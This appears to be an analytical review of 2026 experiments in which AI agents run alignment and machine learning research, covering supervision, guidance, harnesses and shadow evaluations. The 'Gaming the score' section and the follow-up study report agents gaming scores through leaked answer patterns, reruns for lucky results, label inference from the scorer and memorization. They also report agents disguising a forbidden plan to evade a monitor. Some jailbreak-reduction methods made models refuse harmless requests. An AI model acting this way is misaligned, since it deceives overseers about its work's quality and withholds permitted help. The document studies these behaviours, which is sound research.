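Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent has gained 4.6 of the 20 available points, so its PGR is 0.23. At 79.4 per cent, its PGR is 0.97.

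A large student model can beat its teacher because it has already learned much from its general training, and the teacher's labels only have to bring out what it knows. But the student can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise early in training and then fall as it began to fit the teacher's errors.

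Their results varied a lot by task. On ordinary language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when they also rewarded the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the PGR was usually only about 0.1. That is discouraging for supervising research, because judging which answer is better is more like judging research than the other tasks are.

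Calculating PGR also requires correct answers. Researchers have them for a test like this one, but nobody has a list of correct research directions to check an agent's choices against.

### What people supplied

Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, using data on which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

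The human score is a weak baseline. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also adapting methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents' score is also somewhat inflated, because they could submit unlimited solutions and see each one's score on the test data.

People made their most important contributions before the agents started. They chose PGR as the measure of success and built three datasets, on chat preferences, mathematics and code. Each dataset included test questions from a different source or of a different difficulty, to check whether a method worked beyond its training data. They also tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away. In the coding data, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that nobody could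 predict whether a solution was right from the question's difficulty.

Choosing the models also took judgment. The teacher had to do better than guessing but much worse than the student could, and both had to be small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. With larger models, the agents would have had far fewer chances to learn from their results.

Each agent then got one vague direction. In Anthropic's two examples, one agent was told to use interpretability tools and another to think about giving some training examples more weight than others. Nine suggestions for 800 hours of work comes to one for every 89 hours, which is much sparser guidance on research direction than a weekly meeting with a student. But the agents could also get a score whenever they asked for one, which a thesis supervisor can't offer.

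The agents found several quite different methods that beat the human score. The table describes five that Wen and colleagues present as examples.

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Search the student's internal activity for a signal of which answer is better, favour examples where it agrees with the teacher, then tune the student to give the same verdict when the two answers swap places | 0.93 |
| Estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong, and combine its labels with the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
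| Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Train first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Trust a label less if the student makes little progress in learning it | 0.62 |

Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. That suggests their taste was unreliable here, though they do not report how often their expectations were right. A researcher with limited time who followed those expectations would have missed some good methods.

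### Vague directions, detailed ideas and fixed workflows

Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without separate directions. This team made slower progress and, according to Anthropic, finished with a PGR almost three times the human baseline, which is a little under 0.7. It therefore made well over half of the directed team's improvement on the human score without being told where to start. The vague directions may account for the rest, but with only one team of each kind, some of the difference could be luck.

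To see what the directions changed, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as filtering the data or training the student on its own answers. They measured how widely the team was spread across these families by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If five work on one family and four on another, it is 0.99. The undirected agents soon crowded into a few families, while the directed ones stayed spread out.

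More detailed help seems to have made things worse. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas for the agents to carry out. Many were variations on the same few approaches, and further rounds of debate and checking only partly fixed this. Others sounded good but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time by continuing after the first bad result when they could have switched to something better.

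A fixed workflow caused a similar problem. Agents that had to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code and then run the full training did worse than agents with no set procedure. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, they had to run the full training before checking it. Agents without a workflow tended to check the assumption first with a small experiment. Choosing to do that is the tactical side of taste, and the agents seem to have had a fair amount of it.

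The agents could also sometimes tell a bad idea from a badly run experiment. Wen and colleagues compared them with an evolutionary search, which keeps or drops ideas based only on their scores. If training failed because of a poor setting, such a search might abandon the whole direction, while an agent could read the training log, correct the setting and try again.

All of this comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not test it at full scale. Claude wrote the detailed ideas, so their failure doesn't show that detailed ideas from an experienced mentor would do harm. The result is better evidence against committing an agent to an untested plan.

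### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A high score on one dataset could come from a method that suits only that dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' best methods to the mathematics and coding data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

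The hardest test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It tried the method with a PGR of 0.78 in the table, which combines the teacher's labels with the student's opinion. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's opinions poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They tested only this method on the production system, so the others might still work, but there is no evidence yet that any of the nine agents' work improves a production model.

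A research supervisor would want to know early whether a method depends on something specific to the small models. The agents had no reason to find out, because they were asked only to improve PGR on those models. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and new ones afterwards.

### Gaming the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers. Others kept the results of lucky training runs or used the scoring system to work out correct labels. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

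Luck alone can raise a score substantially. If random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 100 runs of the same method will score about 2.5 points above the method's average. With the 20-point gap from the earlier example, that adds about 0.13 to the PGR.

Only a very strict limit on submissions, such as ten over hundreds of hours, suppressed the gaming. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Test questions from a different source didn't always help, because they contained some of the same giveaway patterns.

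A clear explanation of how the work will be judged may prevent some of this. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two leading coding agents the same task, using recordings of Quran recitation, and scored them the same way. One agent aimed for a general solution even when that lowered its score. The other raised its score as far as it could, even memorizing the examples it was scored on. Each behaved consistently across its runs. The memorizing stopped once the agents were told, in one added paragraph, that they would also face examples they hadn't seen. This worked on an agent that was pursuing the stated goal too literally, but it might not work on one that was trying to deceive.

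### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up study dealt with several of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. For each behaviour, other agents first surveyed the research literature. Five agents then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes per method, and sharing their results.

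The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. Chen and colleagues usually combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of 0. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

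| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the best method (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 |
| Deception | 82 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79 |
| Jailbreaks (being tricked into harmful answers) | 67 |
| Social bias | 60 |
| Privacy violation | 57 |
| Power seeking | 41 |
| Hallucination | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26 |

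For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another. These results are much stronger evidence of real improvement than the first experiment provided.

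The check on general abilities was loose. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish them from chance. Chen and colleagues accept that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

The choice of benchmarks made a large difference. In one test, a team working on prompt injection saw its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks with one benchmark each got similar results. On two of those benchmarks, the methods that scored best also tended to make the model refuse harmless requests. The agents were equally capable in every case, so a person who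 chose a single convenient benchmark would have misdirected them and could not have told this from the score.

Cheating was less common than in the first experiment, or at least less successful. A monitor running on Opus 4.8 found attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. In two thirds of these, agents reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, they copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as their best. The true number of attempts is unknown because the monitor may have missed some. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

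Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The data that produced this result contained only about 2,400 examples.

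This comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it could optimize for the same audit that Chen and colleagues used to compare the two models, and because Anthropic's production training has to prevent many problems besides these ten. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 on a general capabilities index compared with 158. The result is encouraging for handing alignment work from one model to its immediate successor, but it provides little evidence about supervision across a large gap in ability.

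### Agents against experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea but could not run an experiment and revise the idea afterwards.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67 per cent of the gap and the best human idea closed 10 per cent. For sycophancy, the agents closed 26 per cent and the best human idea closed 12 per cent.

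This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas on average. They tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, while people proposed between one and seven. If people and agents drew their ideas from the same normal distribution of quality, the best of 150 ideas would still be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. The human ideas also had to work the first time, and scored zero if they failed to improve even one benchmark or damaged the model's abilities too much. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

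For reducing deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. They differed mainly in the details. In this case a person had found the right direction without running any experiments, and the agents' advantage came from being able to refine it by testing.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether human ideas would help agents that could refine them. They gave 30 teams one human idea each to start from, and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. But all the teams had read the same survey of published methods, so even those without a human idea were building on years of human research. The result suggests that one more idea adds little when an agent already has the literature and a score. The experiment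 didn't test guidance during a run, since nobody commented on the agents' results as they came in.

### Whether diversity can replace taste

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by producing many ideas. In the earlier model of choosing among proposals, using a perfect score to pick the best of a hundred random ideas would yield one 2.51 standard deviations better than average. A researcher whose taste made every idea one standard deviation better would reach 2.54 with only ten. So running ten times as many experiments helps about as much as a large improvement in taste, if the score is reliable and the ideas really differ.

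Some evidence suggests that the diversity of an agent's ideas matters. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites research by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which this diversity predicted how well an agent did on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning tasks. *FML-bench* (2025) found that among agent designs using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. But when the language model changed and the design did not, diversity was not decisive, and skills such as reasoning and coding also mattered. These are correlations, and a better agent may explore more widely because it wastes less time on errors.

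Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test on jailbreaks, with seven teams in each of three groups. In the first group, the agents started without a human idea; in the second, all five agents on a team started from the same one; and in the third, each started from a different one. Teams with five different ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for teams that shared an idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all the teams were down to about 0.4 bits, which is what you get when 92 per cent of methods belong to one family and 8 per cent to another. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

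This conflicts with the first experiment, where different starting points kept the agents from converging and seemed to help a lot. The later test is more reliable because it used seven teams of each kind instead of one. But other differences between the tests could also matter. The jailbreak teams started from specific ideas instead of vague directions, and they had a survey of methods already known to work, which gave them good reason to converge. Variety is probably not equally valuable on problems with a well-known solution and problems without one.

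In the rest of the follow-up, the agents relied heavily on known solutions. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used another standard approach. Other automated systems had similar limits. *AutoRL* (2026) concludes that current agents can tune and repair an existing training recipe but have more trouble developing a fundamentally different one. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) describes an agent that quickly turned papers on medical imaging into working code but "does not invent new methods".

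Across the ten failures, scores kept rising while diversity stayed level or fell slightly. Chen and colleagues point out that a typical run reached about 80 per cent of its final score in the first quarter, while the agents were still exploring. Chance would produce the same pattern, so this does not show that exploration was the productive part of the run. If 160 methods were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on the untrained model's score, the best of the first 40 would average 81 per cent of the best of all 160.

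An experiment on sycophancy provides better evidence that direction matters. Chen and colleagues restricted one team to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but let it build any training data it liked. The team tried more methods than any other in the experiment but closed only 4.5 per cent of the gap, while a team with no restriction closed 26.4 per cent. Allowing one additional kind of training objective, which keeps the model close to a chosen version of itself, raised the restricted result to 18.7 per cent. Each setup was run only once, but the differences are large.

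Asking for unusual ideas had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two teams whose proposals an AI judge had to find surprising. These teams matched or beat ordinary teams on the benchmarks. In Petri audits, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Asking for novelty is therefore worth trying when a search gets stuck, but an idea's novelty doesn't show whether it will hold up.

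More agents won't necessarily produce more variety either. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) suggests that language models' tendency to converge on similar ideas may be a property of the models that adding agents can't fix. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which studied ideas for new products, found that telling an agent to make ideas bolder greatly reduced their diversity. Ideas were much more diverse when a person chose the problem and an AI system found the solution, and only people working without AI did better. Giving each agent a vague direction divides the work in a similar way and takes the supervisor very little time.

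Reading each other's results may lead agents to the same method, but it also keeps them from repeating each other's mistakes. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one team working on sycophancy, the team closed 17.1 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3 per cent. The researchers warn that results from identical runs vary by more than this. Still, isolating agents just to keep their ideas different would be risky.

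The price of an experiment probably matters most. In the follow-up, each method took half an hour to train on one processor, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those prices, a team can afford to try many ideas that fail. But some alignment failures may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, so each test could need many long runs. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, and improving agents' decisions about what to try first and when to stop. Those decisions are a large part of research taste, so even on problems with a score, agents may need more taste as experiments get more expensive.

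## Experiments that vary how much direction an AI researcher gets

Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial compared one team of agents that started from vague directions with one that started with none. In 2026, other groups ran more varied comparisons in which they kept an automated research system the same and changed the guidance it received, sometimes on problems with no agreed way to score results.

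Guidance can provide taste, structure (such as a form that an agent has to complete before each experiment), or just persistence (such as an instruction to carry on). One message may provide all three, so we can learn little about what helped by counting messages.

### Guidance at different stages of a project

Of these experiments, *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the most levels of guidance. Its system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from planning and a literature search to a finished paper. AI agents in assigned roles debate the hypotheses and later the results, and software checks that the numbers in the paper came from real runs. Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten small machine learning topics in seven modes, from no guidance to approval of every stage. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

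| Mode | Stages with guidance | Usable papers (of 10) | Mean score | Accept rate (%) | Mean score if failed runs count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0 | 3.4 |
| Early only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5 | 3.6 |
| Late only | Result analysis, drafting, quality gate | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0 | 3.4 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, quality gate | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0 | 5.0 |
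| CoPilot | All six of the early-only and late-only stages | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5 | 6.0 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9 | 3.7 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0 | 5.2 |

The published means and accept rates leave out runs that produced no usable paper. The last column is a recalculation that gives those runs the lowest possible score. CoPilot still comes first, but its lead over Step-by-Step shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8.

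Liu and colleagues conclude that guidance at a few important points works better than either full autonomy or constant oversight. This would help a supervisor with little time. However, no people took part in the comparison. The guidance was scripted expert comments, and every mode received the same script at the stages it covered.

On one topic, the script cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60 so that it could finish in time. On another, about ways of testing a model on data it hasn't seen, the script instructed the system to check that the methods under comparison gave different results. Without guidance, the system had reported zeros for all eight methods and written a paper about them, even though an automatic check had flagged the problem.

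That request is very similar to "Have you looked at the moves?", the question that could have saved Kwa two weeks. Making it takes some taste, because someone has to know which results to distrust. But the examples Liu and colleagues describe are mostly about running and reporting a study properly, much less about choosing which question to study.

A script can't react to surprises as a mentor would, but it may be better than a mentor if its author already knows where the system fails. It would be useful to know whether the author had seen the failure before writing the request to check for differences, because the request fits the failure so closely.

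The scores are also hard to trust. The identical zeros came from the system's own quality gate, an AI stage that decides whether a paper is good enough. CoPilot, Gate-Only, late-only and Step-by-Step all include guidance at this gate, and each averaged above 5. Full autonomy and early-only guidance, which don't include it, averaged 4.0 and 4.3. If the gate produced all the scores, comments there may have raised them more than they improved the papers.

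Luck could explain much of the rest. CoPilot produced accepted papers on seven of the ten topics, compared with five for Step-by-Step and two for full autonomy. If guidance made no difference, a gap as large as seven to two would still appear about 7 per cent of the time. Runs with late-only guidance were no different from autonomous runs until the fourteenth stage, when the guidance began. Yet they produced six usable papers, compared with eight for the autonomous runs, and most failures in the whole comparison happened because the experiments yielded no usable measurements.

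Step-by-Step's result is puzzling too. Step-by-Step covers all of CoPilot's stages, so it should have received the same six comments plus 17 others, mostly approvals. Liu and colleagues argue that needless approvals add noise. But clicking "approve" seems unlikely to undo about two thirds of the benefit of six good comments. The paper also gives two counts of the interventions (6 and 19 for CoPilot, 23 and 29 for Step-by-Step), so the modes may have differed in ways the table doesn't show.

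A little independent evidence suggests that constant check-ins do harm. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested an agent running on GPT-5-mini on ten research tasks. It scored 0.39 on average when it couldn't ask questions and 0.24 when it had to ask one before every step. The only reply it got was an automatic message to continue, so asking took effort and gave it no information. When the agent could choose whether to ask, it asked one question across all ten tasks and usually made assumptions instead. A supervisor who waits for an agent to raise problems may therefore hear about very few of them.

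In AutoResearchClaw, early-only guidance raised the mean score by 0.25 and late-only guidance by 1.05, but CoPilot, which combines them, raised it by 3.24. Liu and colleagues explain that early comments make the experiment feasible, while late comments keep the claims within the evidence. Gate-Only used three comments, the same number as early-only or late-only guidance, but spread them over the project and got a usable paper on every topic. This effect of timing is plausible, and easy enough to test again with real supervisors and independent judges.

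A larger test, covering 25 topics, found a smaller benefit. Two AI reviewers used a detailed rubric to grade the code, the runs and the analysis, without a finished paper. CoPilot scored 0.648 and full autonomy 0.596. Nearly four fifths of the difference came from CoPilot's better analysis of the results.

Repeating a run may be an alternative to guiding it. When Liu and colleagues ran the autonomous system three times per topic and kept the best paper from each topic, those papers averaged 5.62, higher than any guided mode except CoPilot. A run costs about $3 to $15 in model use, much less than paying an expert for an afternoon. But repeating runs only works if the score can identify the best paper. When they switched off the software that checks numbers, accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

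### An oracle for one researcher's taste

A supervisor who can't always be available could try to record their taste and let agents consult the record. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for research on a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of pillars to reach a goal. The robot trains at one pillar density and is scored out of 100 on how often it succeeds at six densities, with extra weight on the most crowded rooms.

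An earlier version of their system tended to drift into small refinements of whatever was currently best. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues made the agents keep a card for each experiment:

1. Before training, the agents write down the finding or open question behind the experiment, the result they expect, and the result that would prove them wrong. They can't change this part once the experiment has run.
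2. After training, they record the robot's success rate at each density.
3. They investigate why the result came out as it did and write down the next open question, which can motivate a later experiment.

The cards stop an agent from deciding afterwards that it had expected the result. In one case, a change improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agents recorded their hypothesis as false because the card had required 3.

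The oracle, called kkanbu, is a language model that answers questions using a database of one researcher's opinions. The database has 54 entries, each with a reason and a level of confidence. The researcher stated 12 directly, and the other 42 came from long interviews conducted by a language model. One entry includes the view that "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". Agents consulted the oracle on what to read, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results and which question to take up next.

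The nurses were interviewed about particular cases, but this interviewer asked about values and what had shaped them, so the answers may be a less reliable guide to the researcher's judgment.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without the oracle on eleven research streams, each a series of experiments on one approach.

| | With the oracle | Without the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
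| Failed hypotheses among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from a newly trained policy | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Streams that beat their reference score, by the study's own rule | 5 | 4 |
| Streams that beat it on a stricter statistical test | 2 | 3 |
| Experiments on adapting behaviour after training | 5 | 0 |

Neither version drifted, and the scores don't clearly favour either. The agents without the oracle found the best trained policy after two failed experiments, and they showed good research judgment without any advice on taste. They worked out that the robot couldn't learn to sidestep because the expert program it was imitating never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames. They added sidestepping and braking to the expert, recorded new examples and retrained the robot.

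The agents with the oracle got the highest score, 92.4, by adding a filter that corrects the robot's movements to avoid collisions. The filter improved an existing policy by 4.9 points without any training. The agents chose the filter's setting from five candidates using the same tests that produced the score, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

The oracle had a clearer effect on where the agents looked. Its database names four places to search for improvements: the data, the assumptions built into the model, the training objective, and adaptation after training. Agents with the oracle ran five experiments on adaptation, and agents without it ran none. If those five had been distributed at random among all 79 experiments, the chance of them all coming from agents with the oracle would have been about 5 per cent. The five weren't independent, since one idea often leads to several experiments,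 so the evidence is weaker than this. If the list of four places made the difference, adding a single line to the instructions might have had the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues report that the oracle's boldest suggestions led to the most expensive negative results, that its numerical predictions were routinely wrong, and that its hypotheses succeeded no more often than those of the agents working without it. The oracle changed the direction of the research but did not make the agents better at predicting what would work.

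They also credit the oracle with carrying lessons between streams. Without it, about seven streams separately discovered the problem with the expert program before one of them fixed it, whereas with it, a failure in one stream influenced the design of another within a day. This is useful, but it looks more like memory than taste. The database was frozen and the oracle remembered nothing between sessions, so the lessons must have come from the agents' questions or from the way that version was run.

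This last possibility is a serious problem because a different researcher operated each version, so any difference between the versions could come from the operator. The version without the oracle also had a lot of the researcher's taste built in, since the cards require explanations and success in unfamiliar conditions raises the score. It may have had even more, because Zhang and colleagues write that it used no record of the researcher's taste but mention in their appendix a fixed summary of the same database for that version.

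So the experiment measures what an oracle adds to a system that already reflects its owner's taste, which seems to be variety. It can't show that the cards prevented drift, because both versions used them. The only system without cards is the earlier one, which also lacked the new system's specialized agents and code reviews.

### Holding agents to their own proposals

In Station, a shared environment for AI researchers, the supervisor is also an AI agent, but it is instructed not to suggest research directions. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) worried that without a score, agents would abandon hard questions for easier ones and then find reasons to call the easier ones important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

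Six agents, built on models from three companies, work in Station for 300 rounds. Each agent sends the supervisor a proposal that explains why a human researcher would care about the question. The supervisor approves almost any complete proposal, then holds the agent to it for at least 60 rounds. It meets regularly with each agent and refuses requests to change direction unless the work has become impossible. The supervisor can't run experiments or publish papers itself.

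Agents also have to review their own work every 50 rounds. GPT-5.5 writes each review in the role of an outside expert, whatever model the agent normally runs on. Du and Chung present these reviews as a way to encourage persistence and better judgment of what matters. One review prompt calls for a 60-round plan and another for new ideas. A third instructs the reviewer to choose a research taste modelled on a leader in the field, which the agent should keep even when experiments fail. The supervisor therefore supplies persistence and some structure, but the reviews can also supply taste.

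Du and Chung tested Station on questions from three recent machine learning papers. They gave the agents each paper's question and materials but withheld its findings, then counted how many the agents rediscovered with evidence. Station rediscovered 62.7 per cent on average, while no other system they tested rediscovered more than 20.6 per cent.

They removed the supervisor and the reviews on only one of the three tasks, in which the agents investigate whether a game-playing network plans ahead, a question similar to Kwa's about KataGo. The share of findings recovered fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, a drop of about two of the paper's eleven findings. The agents still detected signs of planning inside the network, but were less likely to test whether changing those internal signals changed the network's behaviour.

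The scoring here is better than in AutoResearchClaw. GPT-5.5 marked the reports, but an author of the original paper also marked six of them without knowing which system had written each one, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgments. The models may have seen the original paper in training, but this applies equally with and without the two mechanisms.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Du and Chung ran each version only three times, on one task. They also removed both mechanisms together, so we can't tell which one helped. They report that projects lasted 67.0 rounds on average with the mechanisms and 55.5 without, but a rule that forces agents to stay on a project for 60 rounds will make projects longer. They also report that agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7 per cent of the reviews, but not how often agents do this without a review.

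Persistence alone doesn't easily explain the timing of the discoveries. By round 100, the full system had recovered 72.4 per cent of the findings on this task, compared with 75.8 per cent at the end. Agents work alone for their first 20 rounds and then commit to a project for at least 60, so few could have finished more than one commitment by round 100. If the mechanisms caused the improvement, they caused most of it by then. Persistence might still have produced discoveries that weren't in the original paper, which this measure would miss.

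One of Du and Chung's examples suggests that a good comment may matter more than a long commitment. An agent was studying how the network represents walls and corridors, which never move and have little to do with planning. After a review pointed this out, the agent applied the same method to the boxes the network has to push. It didn't need to start again, because only the object of study was wrong. A human mentor could have made the same comment in one sentence.

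Most of the agents' other ideas were less promising. Du and Chung asked one author of the original paper to rate the 24 proposals that didn't overlap with its findings. The author scored 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. This is only one person's opinion, and an author may favour the questions they chose to study. Leaving out the proposals that matched the paper also removed some of the agents' best ideas. Even so, this is a poor record for agents that had to explain why people would care about their work.

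It also makes the supervisor's rule look risky, because a supervisor who approves nearly everything and then forbids changes will keep agents on bad projects as well as good ones. Anthropic's agents had already wasted computing time by sticking with bad ideas, but they had a score, so a bad result gave them good reason to try something else. Without a score, an agent that gives up may just be moving to an easier question, but someone should probably still check whether a project deserves 60 rounds before enforcing them.

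### Workflows, reminders and stalled projects

Developers often surround a model with a harness, a program that decides when the model should search, revise or hand work to other agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested how much of the harness is still useful in machine learning competitions with fixed scoring. The simplest system was one agent that worked for 24 hours with a few basic tools and got a short prompt to continue whenever it stopped.

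Letting the model run code and look at files helped far more than anything else. Beyond that, it hardly mattered whether a harness made the model refine its latest solution, refine its best one, use a formula to balance old and new ideas, or start afresh each time. The long session won medals more often than any of these. On a set of 14 competitions, it won a medal 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent when the model could delegate work to other agents. When three agents worked in parallel and could message each other, the rate was 33.3 per cent. The messages may not be the only cause of the lower rate, because the three agents shared one machine and often failed to submit their best solution.

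In the logs, the strong model tried a range of methods early on and gradually turned to improving and combining the ones that worked, without a program directing it to do so. This may be why it needed so little help. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, seemed to do better with one of the more elaborate harnesses. Structure may therefore partly replace judgment that a model lacks and become less useful as the model improves.

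The prompts to continue only told the agent to keep working. Every version of the long session received them, so the comparison doesn't show how much they helped. They also arrived only when the agent stopped, unlike reminders at fixed times, which could reach an agent while it is busy with the wrong idea. The agent could always check its progress against a validation score, so Brilliantov and colleagues provide little evidence about open-ended projects, where an agent may not know that it is stuck.

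*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *PaperClaw*, a system that fixes the criteria for each hypothesis before the experiment, much like the robot cards, and lets a person comment on or redirect the work at any stage. Human guidance seemed to help mainly with the problem of getting stuck. The person can supply taste, structure or a push to continue, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

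Ye and colleagues had Claude score one paper that the system wrote alone and one that it wrote with human guidance. Their table lists the scores as 6.5 and 7.0 out of 10, but their text reports a tie at 7.0. The papers were on different topics, so a half-point difference would mean little. A third paper, from an autonomous run that stalled before producing any results, scored 3.0.

Ye and colleagues conclude that human steering mainly helps the weakest runs. This is plausible, since a person would quickly notice a paper with no results. But they don't report what happened when someone intervened to rescue that run. One could test whether it needed human judgment or only needed to be told to continue by restarting it several times from the point where it stalled, with a person's comments in half of the restarts and a plain instruction to continue in the others.

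## Records of open-ended projects run by AI agents

A log of a whole project can show where an agent's judgment failed, which a score for the finished paper can't. The most detailed logs of agents working without a score come from Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a finished paper that was not yet public, then had that paper's authors review the agent's paper as a conference submission. The agent therefore could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

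Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits for the model, and separate credits for experiments. One agent had to find out whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other had to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when the model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the correct answers, and use something specific to this kind of model.

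The original authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents fixed every error except one bug in the software that ran them, so engineering was not the obstacle. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

### From good first ideas to weak papers

The original authors found both agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the first results came in.

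The personality agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. It also gave up its most interesting claim, that the traits would carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, because an early test found no effect. It then used a lot of computing time to show that this negative result held for larger models.

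The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It concluded that no alarm of the intended kind could work, and wrote a paper arguing this. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

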